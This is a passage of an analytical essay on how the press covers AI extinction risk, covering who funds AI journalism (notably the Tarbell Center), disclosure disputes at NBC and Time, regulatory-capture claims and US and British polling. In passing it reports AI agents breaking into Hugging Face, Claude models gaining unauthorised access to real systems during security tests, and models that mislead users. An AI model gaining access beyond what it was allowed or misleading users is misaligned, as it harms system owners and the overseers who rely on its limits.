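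### Money for work on present harms

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found little evidence that organisations working on present harms had lost attention or money that year. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. It also renewed its support for Hanna's employer, the Distributed AI Research Institute, with a slightly larger sum.

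Grunewald also compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and the people who study them. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose moderately and interest in copyright fell moderately. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The results hold only if no hidden cause, such as a big news event, affected both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald admits is unrealistic. He worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction side of the debate. He called each piece of evidence weak on its own, and his data covered only the first few months after the extinction statement.

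Later grants support the same conclusion. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on people, including jobs, education and democracy. The first $18 million was granted in 2026. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reports that nine organisations received $500,000 each, including Hanna's institute and the AI Now Institute, another critic of the industry.

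This evidence counts against the strongest version of the charge, that talk of extinction leaves these organisations badly short of money. It doesn't show how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### How likely must a disaster be?

Even if discussing extinction takes some attention from present harms, it may be worth doing. That depends on how much attention extinction deserves, which Price addressed in his reply to *Nature*. He first made the argument with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and developed it in his own article the following year.

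Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. He thinks people accept this in practice but forget it in public debate, so he offers the slogan "big bang, low bar".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

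Price then asks what risk from AI would be acceptable with eight billion lives at stake instead of seven. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights.

A simple calculation shows why the limit is so low:

expected deaths = probability of the disaster × number of people it would kill

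The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster gives a shuttle launch with a crew of seven an expected loss of 0.07 deaths. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 800 deaths. At 0.38%, the chance of extinction by 2100 in the study of skilled forecasters and other experts, the expected loss is about 30 million deaths. If the forecasters' figure is a thousand times too high, the expected loss is still about 30,000.

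The comparison with flights is loose, because humanity does not take the same gamble millions of times, as airlines do. The calculation also leaves out the many present harms that don't involve death, such as a wrongful arrest or a refused loan. And expected loss measures how bad a danger is, but not how much good attention would do. An hour of a legislator's time may achieve more against fraud, where the remedies are known, than against a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

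The most serious objection is that the rule seems to let any extreme claim win. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can raise the number of victims until the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but answers that people should rely on experts to decide which dangers are credible, and that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His first point works well against the stranger, who has no expertise. His second is weaker, because the experts' probabilities are guesses that can change enormously with the wording of the question. The case for taking AI seriously is stronger if it also rests on things others can examine, such as a proposed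 mechanism or the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The rule can also support opposite policies. Someone could argue that slowing AI down might leave humanity without a defence against a pandemic or an asteroid, and assign that an enormous expected loss too. The rule is more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of a leading argument for existential risk, says that the unusual level of political concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. This is compatible with Price's rule if more drastic responses require stronger proof, so that a worldwide ban needs much more support than a study or a news investigation.

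Price is most convincing about *Nature*'s tone. The editors dismissed warnings from leading scientists as "fearmongering", without a comparable body of expertise to show that the danger was negligible. But his argument does not refute their claim about distraction, because even if the risk of extinction deserves attention, it could still draw attention away from present harms. Price wants researchers and regulators to work on both.

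The rule also doesn't excuse reporters who pass on warnings without testing them. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. They can do this because doctors examine the patients with chest pain and send home those who are well. The *Challenger* engineers could name the part that might fail and the temperature that made it dangerous, so a reporter who had heard their warning that night could have asked NASA about both.

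## Who pays for the reporting, and who gains from it?

Reporters need time and technical knowledge to question the people who build AI, and many newsrooms can't pay for much of either. Donors who worry about AI's dangers now cover some reporters' salaries, while AI companies pay publishers for their articles and archives. Critics of either funding source often say little about the other.

### How the Tarbell Center works

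Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit, in 2022. Its main programme is a year-long fellowship (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*). Fellows take a remote course from June, meet for a week-long summit, and work in a newsroom from September to May. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time. Tarbell pays the fellows, and the newsroom's editors supervise them. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for people with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI.

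The first fellowship, in 2023, attracted more than 950 applications for seven places. By 2025 there were 16 fellows.

According to a 2025 fundraising appeal, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell also offered residencies for senior writers and grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual reporting projects. It publishes Transformer, a newsletter edited by Shakeel Hashim, who has urged newsrooms to stop treating AGI as a fringe concern.

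In October 2026 the Tarbell Center announced a much bigger plan to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first $480,000 is for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Both men had made appeals like Hashim's.

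Most of Tarbell's money comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* records a $999,000 grant in September 2023, made on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy had originally put the grant at $575,000. Open Philanthropy classified the money as support for "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so the donor was trying to strengthen a movement as well as journalism.

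Other funders give less. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) lists $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $807,000 from Jaan Tallinn in its 2026 round. A database that Manifund compiled from public sources puts the total since 2022 at almost $26 million. Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million of that, or 89%, which is a small part of its spending on AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts that spending at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

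The same donors also fund organisations that reporters quote. In the 2026 round, Tallinn gave $1,305,000 to the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". He and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, a campaign group, and $351,000 to AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers. A Tarbell fellow who interviews any of these groups shares a funder with them. Both donors invested in Anthropic in 2021, so they have a financial interest in a company that fellows cover.

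### What the firewall covers

Tarbell promises that its donors have no say in what fellows write, and that fellows and their newsrooms decide what to cover. It says in Idealist's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* that it chooses whom to fund by "merit and understanding, not ideological alignment".

Its recruitment material describes a more specific purpose. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024 applications open*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists, called journalism a neglected career among people who want to reduce AI's risks. Tarbell hoped that fellows would "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". For 2025, it sought people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it instead sought people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, which could also describe people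 who are optimistic about AI.

In the fundraising appeal, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about such risks among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. An organisation that sees scepticism about these risks as a problem isn't neutral about them, even if it does not intervene in any story.

Some of the people who choose the reporting grants also have ties to Tarbell. Creative Writing News describes an "independent panel" that includes Hashim, Newton and Timothy B. Lee, editor of the newsletter Understanding AI. Hashim works for Tarbell, Newton's podcast has Tarbell funding, and Lee's newsletter employed a reporter whom Tarbell paid. The other two judges listed are an editor at The Wall Street Journal and a former editor at Axios. These ties make the panel less independent than described, but they don't show that anyone judged applications unfairly.

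Some recipients tell readers a good deal about their funding. Lee announced in Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that he had taken over the reporter's salary from Tarbell. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, promises a disclosure in any story about a funder, and bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover. It also states Transformer's view that advanced AI could pose risks to society as a whole.

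### The NBC News disclosure

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly issued legal threats to non-profits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story. The NBC story's author was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in the story. NBC then added a disclosure without drawing attention to it.

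OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Crosson said Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

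OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start. But the connection was weaker than it sounded, because the institute had earmarked its $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants to established journalists, not for the fellowship that paid NBC's reporter. According to Tani, OpenAI was not frustrated with the reporting itself. The missing disclosure gave readers a reason to check the story carefully, which they could do by asking the non-profits what OpenAI had sent them.

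Tani thought that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", including some that were critical of Anthropic. But he advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow, but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work.

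### The Time cover

A similar dispute followed *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), Time's cover story on the September warnings, which Perrigo wrote with Harry Booth and Naomi Nix. Time published it online on 15 September. The cover, dated 12 October, shows a chatbot window containing the question "How dangerous are you?" (La Nación, *La impactante tapa de la revista Time sobre los avances*, 2026).

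That day the writer Jordan Schachtel posted on X that Tarbell funded two of the authors and that Time had not disclosed this. Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, repeated the claim and identified the two as Booth and Perrigo. It gave no evidence except Schachtel's post and wrote only that Time had "reportedly" left readers uninformed.

Booth does have a link to Tarbell, which named him in its 2025 appeal as an example of a fellow it had placed at Time. The appeal did not name Perrigo, and neither Schachtel nor Townhall offered any evidence linking him to Tarbell. Perrigo was already known for other work at Time. The Orwell Foundation's *Billy Perrigo* lists his investigations of the conditions of Facebook's content moderators in Africa.

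It is less clear whether Tarbell was still paying Booth in September 2026. By July, Time's *Harry Booth* described him as a reporter in its London bureau and did not mention Tarbell, whereas Time's *Tharin Pillay* describes another journalist as an editorial fellow "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship". The difference suggests that Booth had moved to Time's payroll but doesn't prove it, because Tarbell sometimes pays for a fellow to stay another year. If Tarbell was still paying him, the cover story needed a disclosure; otherwise, a line on his author page would have been enough.

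Time's readers might also want to know how Booth gets access to AI companies. For an earlier cover story, he spent three days inside Anthropic's headquarters. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, he thanked an Anthropic employee for "deep access" and for not avoiding hard questions. Reporters need access, but a company can withdraw it from someone whose work it dislikes.

The critics have interests and politics too. Schachtel called Tarbell an organisation "controlled by" Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Tarbell's money. That gives the foundation influence, which isn't the same as control. Schachtel and Townhall stressed his donations to Kamala Harris, which have no bearing on whether a story about AI is accurate. Townhall recommended trusting free markets over new regulation and ended with an appeal for subscribers, but it conceded that the funding didn't necessarily make the concerns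 about AI unfounded.

### Do funded reporters write differently?

No one appears to have shown that donor-funded fellowships change what reporters cover. The closest attempt is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may write about those subjects just as often.

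The subjects it lists also don't fit well with the idea that Tarbell pays for stories about extinction. They include deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, cheating, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna want the press to cover this kind of harm. Only one subject, models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is close to the extinction argument. Booth has also covered a mix of subjects, and between October 2025 and July 2026 he wrote about AI safety rankings, the Hugging Face break-in, nuclear fusion, white-collar jobs and a Brazilian surveillance start-up.

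Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in 2025. He said that the Tarbell fellows who had contacted him had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than more senior colleagues. He was speaking from direct experience, but he was also explaining why Tarbell should get money.

A fair test would have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of selection. People who apply for an AI fellowship already care about AI, so they might have written the same stories without the fellowship. Tarbell turns away many applicants, and some of them presumably become reporters anyway. Researchers could compare stories by applicants who were barely accepted with stories by those who were narrowly rejected, using raters who didn't know which group had written each story.

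Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a better argument than the Examiner does, in much angrier language. It reports that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per story its grants support, and that its staff decide when the judges disagree. The article argues that choosing which reporters to fund is a form of editorial power, even if nobody at Tarbell sees a draft.

That is correct. A firewall lets editors keep a donor out of a story, but the donor's money may be the reason the story exists. Tarbell wants the press to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and it hopes to support 10,000 stories by 2030. If it succeeds, it could influence which issues people think matter without editing any of the stories.

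The same argument applies to donors with other priorities. Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists in covering AI, with the aim of "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". The foundation was backing one side of the distraction argument. It also funds the Algorithmic Justice League and Hanna's institute, so a reporter it helped to train could easily quote its grantees.

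Donors also fund reporting on subjects other than AI. For example, the Outrider Foundation paid for a reporter to cover nuclear security at Time, which announced the arrangement publicly.

### What AI companies pay publishers

AI companies pay the press far more than Tarbell does, mostly for licences to use publishers' work in training models or answering users' questions. News Corp signed such a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. That is about $50 million a year, nearly twice what Tarbell has received in total.

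Time, the Atlantic, Vox Media and the Guardian have also made deals with OpenAI but have not disclosed the prices. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, but later licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

Some of the money comes as grants. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* says that journalism funded by philanthropy must protect its independence, "both real and perceived". In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft promised up to $10 million, half of it in credits, to help five American news organisations use AI. Microsoft also sponsored a news feed at Semafor, which later reported on Tarbell's funding.

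Credits also benefit the companies because a newsroom that builds its tools around one company's models may find it hard to switch to another's.

Disclosure is uneven here as well. Vox, for example, tells readers of its AI stories that its parent company has a partnership with OpenAI and that its reporting remains independent. The note is useful but omits the value of the deal, which readers need to judge how much the publisher depends on it.

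These payments don't prove bias any more than Tarbell's do. Time signed its deal with OpenAI in June 2024 and still published "The AI Tipping Point" two years later. Marc Benioff, who bought the magazine in 2018, co-founded the software company Salesforce, which invested in Anthropic. Townhall mentioned neither the OpenAI deal nor the Anthropic investment. Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* quoted a reader who found the story so one-sided that it was "almost like someone paid for it". Anyone pursuing that suspicion would have to consider a donor who fears AI, a company that sells it and an owner whose firm invested in that company's rival.

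### Is the fear a sales pitch?

The suspicion extends from reporters to the people they quote. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) says that everyone telling the extinction story "is selling you something". Messer's own forecast of "the most magical age in human history" could also be used to sell something.

If talk of extinction were mainly marketing, most of the warnings would come from people who sell AI. Executives would sound more frightened in public, where customers and investors can hear them, than in private. Companies would welcome alarming coverage, or at least not fight it.

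Some evidence fits the claim that fear of AI helps the companies building it. A product that might overpower humanity sounds very capable, and several executives who warn about AI are still building it. The warnings evidently didn't spoil Anthropic's stock market debut, but its share price can't show that they helped, because investors had many other reasons to buy.

The first prediction fails for many of the best-known advocates. Bostrom, Hinton and Yudkowsky had no AI product to sell, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, although he kept those in OpenAI. Such people can still gain book sales, donations or status by attracting attention to their views, but so can people who deny the danger.

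Coxon's claim that executives play down their fear in public contradicts the second prediction, since companies using fear as advertising would be more likely to publicize it. He is only one witness to those conversations, so reporters should look for others.

Companies also don't seem to like the coverage. Tani describes OpenAI and its allies as trying to brighten the "dark portrait" of their industry in the media, and OpenAI has hired experienced political staff. OpenAI's complaint to NBC was about a story on its legal tactics, not on extinction. Still, a company that thought frightening stories sold its products would have little reason to want more positive coverage.

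Some of the most alarming news has also hurt the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to La Nación, the testers had deliberately switched off some protections. Michael Serazio could fairly say that even this admission makes the models look powerful, but it also gives customers a reason to worry about their own systems and governments a reason to intervene.

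The marketing theory is strongest when applied to particular statements. When a chief executive describes an unreleased model as dangerously capable, a reporter should ask for evidence of both the danger and the capability.

### Is it a bid to shut out rivals?

Townhall and the Dossier suspect a different motive, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Townhall suggests that companies calling for regulation could gain "a government-built monopoly", and the Dossier says Anthropic wants a "regulatory moat".

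The idea is economically sound. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company might gladly pay if the rule drove its small competitors out of business.

This theory is hard to reconcile with the version of the marketing argument in which companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. A company might seek rules that hurt its rivals while resisting rules that hurt itself. Critics who claim this should be able to say which rules the company supported and who would have borne the cost.

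OpenAI's record gives the theory some support. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models, which could favour companies already able to meet the licensing conditions. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI seems to want to choose its own rules, but if it had mainly wanted high barriers to entry, it would have had less reason to lobby for weaker rules in Europe.

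OpenAI's later conduct looks even less like regulatory capture. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's claim that companies want to hold off regulation fits these actions better than the claim that they want to use it to build a monopoly.

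Anthropic is a more plausible suspect because it has supported regulation more consistently. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California safety law that succeeded the vetoed bill. However, the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties cover Anthropic and its largest competitors but spare start-ups, which is the opposite of what a company trying to shut out newcomers would want. Anthropic may still benefit, because complying with rules based on its existing practices would cost it less than it would cost a less careful rival.

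Dario Amodei's September proposal that leading companies agree to limit the rate of progress deserves closer scrutiny. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can protect their profits as well as the public, and a slowdown could keep the leading company ahead. Reporters can ask who would set the limits, whether outsiders could check them, and whether a new company could overtake Anthropic without breaking the agreement.

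## Does the coverage change what the public believes?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

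Much of this unease predates Coxon's resignation, although both polls came out within weeks of it, which makes the coverage look like an obvious cause. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compares five surveys conducted that year, four of them before September. In every survey, more people were negative than positive, though the gap depended on the answers people could choose. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

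Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample the same question. The longest record of opinion about AI and extinction comes from an opt-in panel, so its results warrant some caution.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew Research Center has polled, according to its *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% call it negative and only 10% positive. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries where many use AI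 daily tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain fear of AI. These comparisons can't show what the press contributed, because the countries also differ in their economies, politics and trust in companies.

### Being concerned, expecting it and putting it first

Poll results on extinction vary widely with the question asked. Quinnipiac's 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In April, YouGov (2026) asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could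 end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters told The Argument, an American magazine, that extinction by AI was likely.

The polls also differed in their dates and methods, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap between 73% and 27%. But "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone may think extinction is very unlikely and still be very concerned because it would be so terrible. Roser writes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. Most people who say they are concerned probably do believe that, but we can't tell from their answer how large they think the risk is.

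A mid-September poll for Politico did ask about the size of the risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of 2,064 adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams added these groups together and described them all as fearful in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The largest group had chosen "moderate", which could mean a 1% risk to one person and a 30% risk to another.

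Another YouGov result shows how loosely people answer such questions. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so that share should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later. The difference is small enough to be chance, but AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers when AI Impacts asked them about extinction from AI and extinction from a failure to control it.

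Extinction usually ranks low when people can compare it with other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 54% of it increasing inequality and 33% of it causing extinction, the lowest figure reported. In YouGov's April poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes and 45% about lost jobs. Among 15 other harms, the reinforcement of social biases worried the fewest people, with 37% very concerned.

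In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in several countries picked the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% included robots or AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same pattern from a poll taken in the week after Amodei's essay.

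Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction may have little effect on people's priorities. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, taken around the start of June, 27% thought extinction likely, but only about one in 13 of them (about 2% of all voters) named AI as one of their two most important issues. That share is only slightly higher than the 6% among voters in general.

These voters may care about the danger and still put prices or health care first, although Jain's headline says they "don't care". They may also think that voting can't do much about it. Or some may have said "likely" without much thought, which would make the 27% a poor guide to what people really expect.

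### The same question since 2023

The best way to look for a change is to compare answers to the same question over time. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and it has since repeated the question in the same words. The table shows the results alongside press coverage from the same time.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Coverage at the time |
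|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Five days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in Time |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Less than three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | End of a quieter year |
| March 2025 | 37% | Just before "AI 2027" |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | Between "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 45% | Days after *The AI Doc* opened |

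MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the low figure for 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025. Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around four points, so small changes from one poll to the next may be due to chance, but the difference between 36% and 45% is too large to be.

Public concern was high in 2023, fell when there was less coverage and rose again when the warnings returned. But the polling series has no reading from before the pause letter, so it can't show whether the letter or Yudkowsky's essay raised concern. Several of the biggest stories of 2023, including Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and Time's cover, came after the first poll. When YouGov asked again that November, concern was slightly lower than in early April, so any large effect those stories had on the public didn't last until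 then.

The 2025 rise in concern about extinction might have happened even without stories about extinction, because Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47%. During the last three months of that period, more people also became very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity.

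The rest of the survey also changed. In April 2023 the extinction question was the third of three, according to YouGov. In April 2026 it was last in a published list of 30, after questions about deepfakes, lost jobs and whether people trusted AI with deadly force. Thinking about other dangers first could make someone more worried about extinction, or make extinction seem remote by comparison.

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, although they may have seen them in different outlets. If coverage had simply frightened whoever read it, conservatives should have become more worried too. Party loyalty is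 a plausible reason they didn't, since Donald Trump opposed slowing AI down.

Polling on general attitudes toward AI goes back further. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It then barely moved, and was 52% again in June 2026. The jump came in the year when extinction risk reached the front pages, but also when millions of people first tried ChatGPT.

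Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. This trend differs from Pew's, but both can be right. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become much more worried and still give the same answer.

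### Before and after September 2026

The coverage in September 2026 did reach people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, as the newspaper said, but the poll had only 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

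Other general measures changed little. When Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm and good in September, 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in March. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held a similar view in February, as did 71% in a May Economist poll by YouGov (2026). These three pollsters used different wording and methods, so their figures can't show a change of a few points, but they give no sign that opinion changed greatly in September.

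None of these comparisons is specifically about extinction, and none measures changes in how strongly people feel. A person who thought AI was advancing too fast in February and had become much more worried about it by October would have given the same answer both times.

British evidence suggests a bigger effect. The polling company Opinium asked Britons whether the warnings had changed their behaviour. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Most of those who changed their habits had cut down rather than stopped.

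Opinium's Priya Minhas concluded that the public conversation was affecting behaviour as well as attitudes. The poll is weak evidence for that because it relies on people to report how much they use AI and why that changed. People often misjudge their own reasons, and this question suggested one to them. Someone who had tired of a chatbot in August could sincerely blame the news in September. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after the warnings would be a much better test.

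### Why the timing proves so little

Even a clear rise after a burst of coverage would have several possible causes:

change in the poll = effect of the coverage + effect of everything else + sampling error

A larger sample reduces the last term, but it can't separate the first two. Between 2023 and 2026, "everything else" included a great deal.

Some people would have worried about what AI systems did, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Most people learned of the break-in from the press, so their worry was in one sense a media effect. But critics of the coverage object mainly to the prominence it gives to predictions, which is different from reporting an event.

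Fear for jobs also grew. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In a survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, that share rose from 73% to 79%, and attitudes to AI became less favorable after two years of improvement. People who fear for their income may become more willing to believe other bad news about AI.

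Job fears don't fully explain concern about extinction, though. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Concern about extinction rose during the last few months of that period.

People were also using AI more themselves. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while daily users rose from 14% to 21%. This could push opinion either way. Among Americans who used AI at least weekly in June 2025, 51% expected it to be good for society. But in late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about extinction than the public as a whole, by 49% to 36%.

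Public anxiety about AI can also influence the coverage. Editors notice which stories attract readers, so if the public is already anxious, they have a reason to print more warnings. Coverage and concern would then rise together even if the coverage persuaded nobody.

Researchers can't tell whether coverage changes beliefs just by comparing people who read many stories about extinction with people who read few, because those who seek out such stories are probably more worried to begin with. One person can also have several reasons for worrying about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, saying that "people relate to that".

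### What experiments can add

Experiments avoid the problem by choosing at random who sees what. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster. This is good evidence that such coverage can change what people say straight after reading it, but the experiments don't show how long the change lasts or what happens when the same people see a rebuttal the next day.

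The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, has also run tests. It has asked people about the likely causes of human extinction, shown them an article or video about AI, and then asked them again. People who answer the same question twice within minutes can often guess what the researchers hope to find. The organisation also has a stake in the result, since a large effect would support its belief that publicity works. Its results would be much more persuasive with a comparison group that saw something unrelated and a second survey some weeks later.

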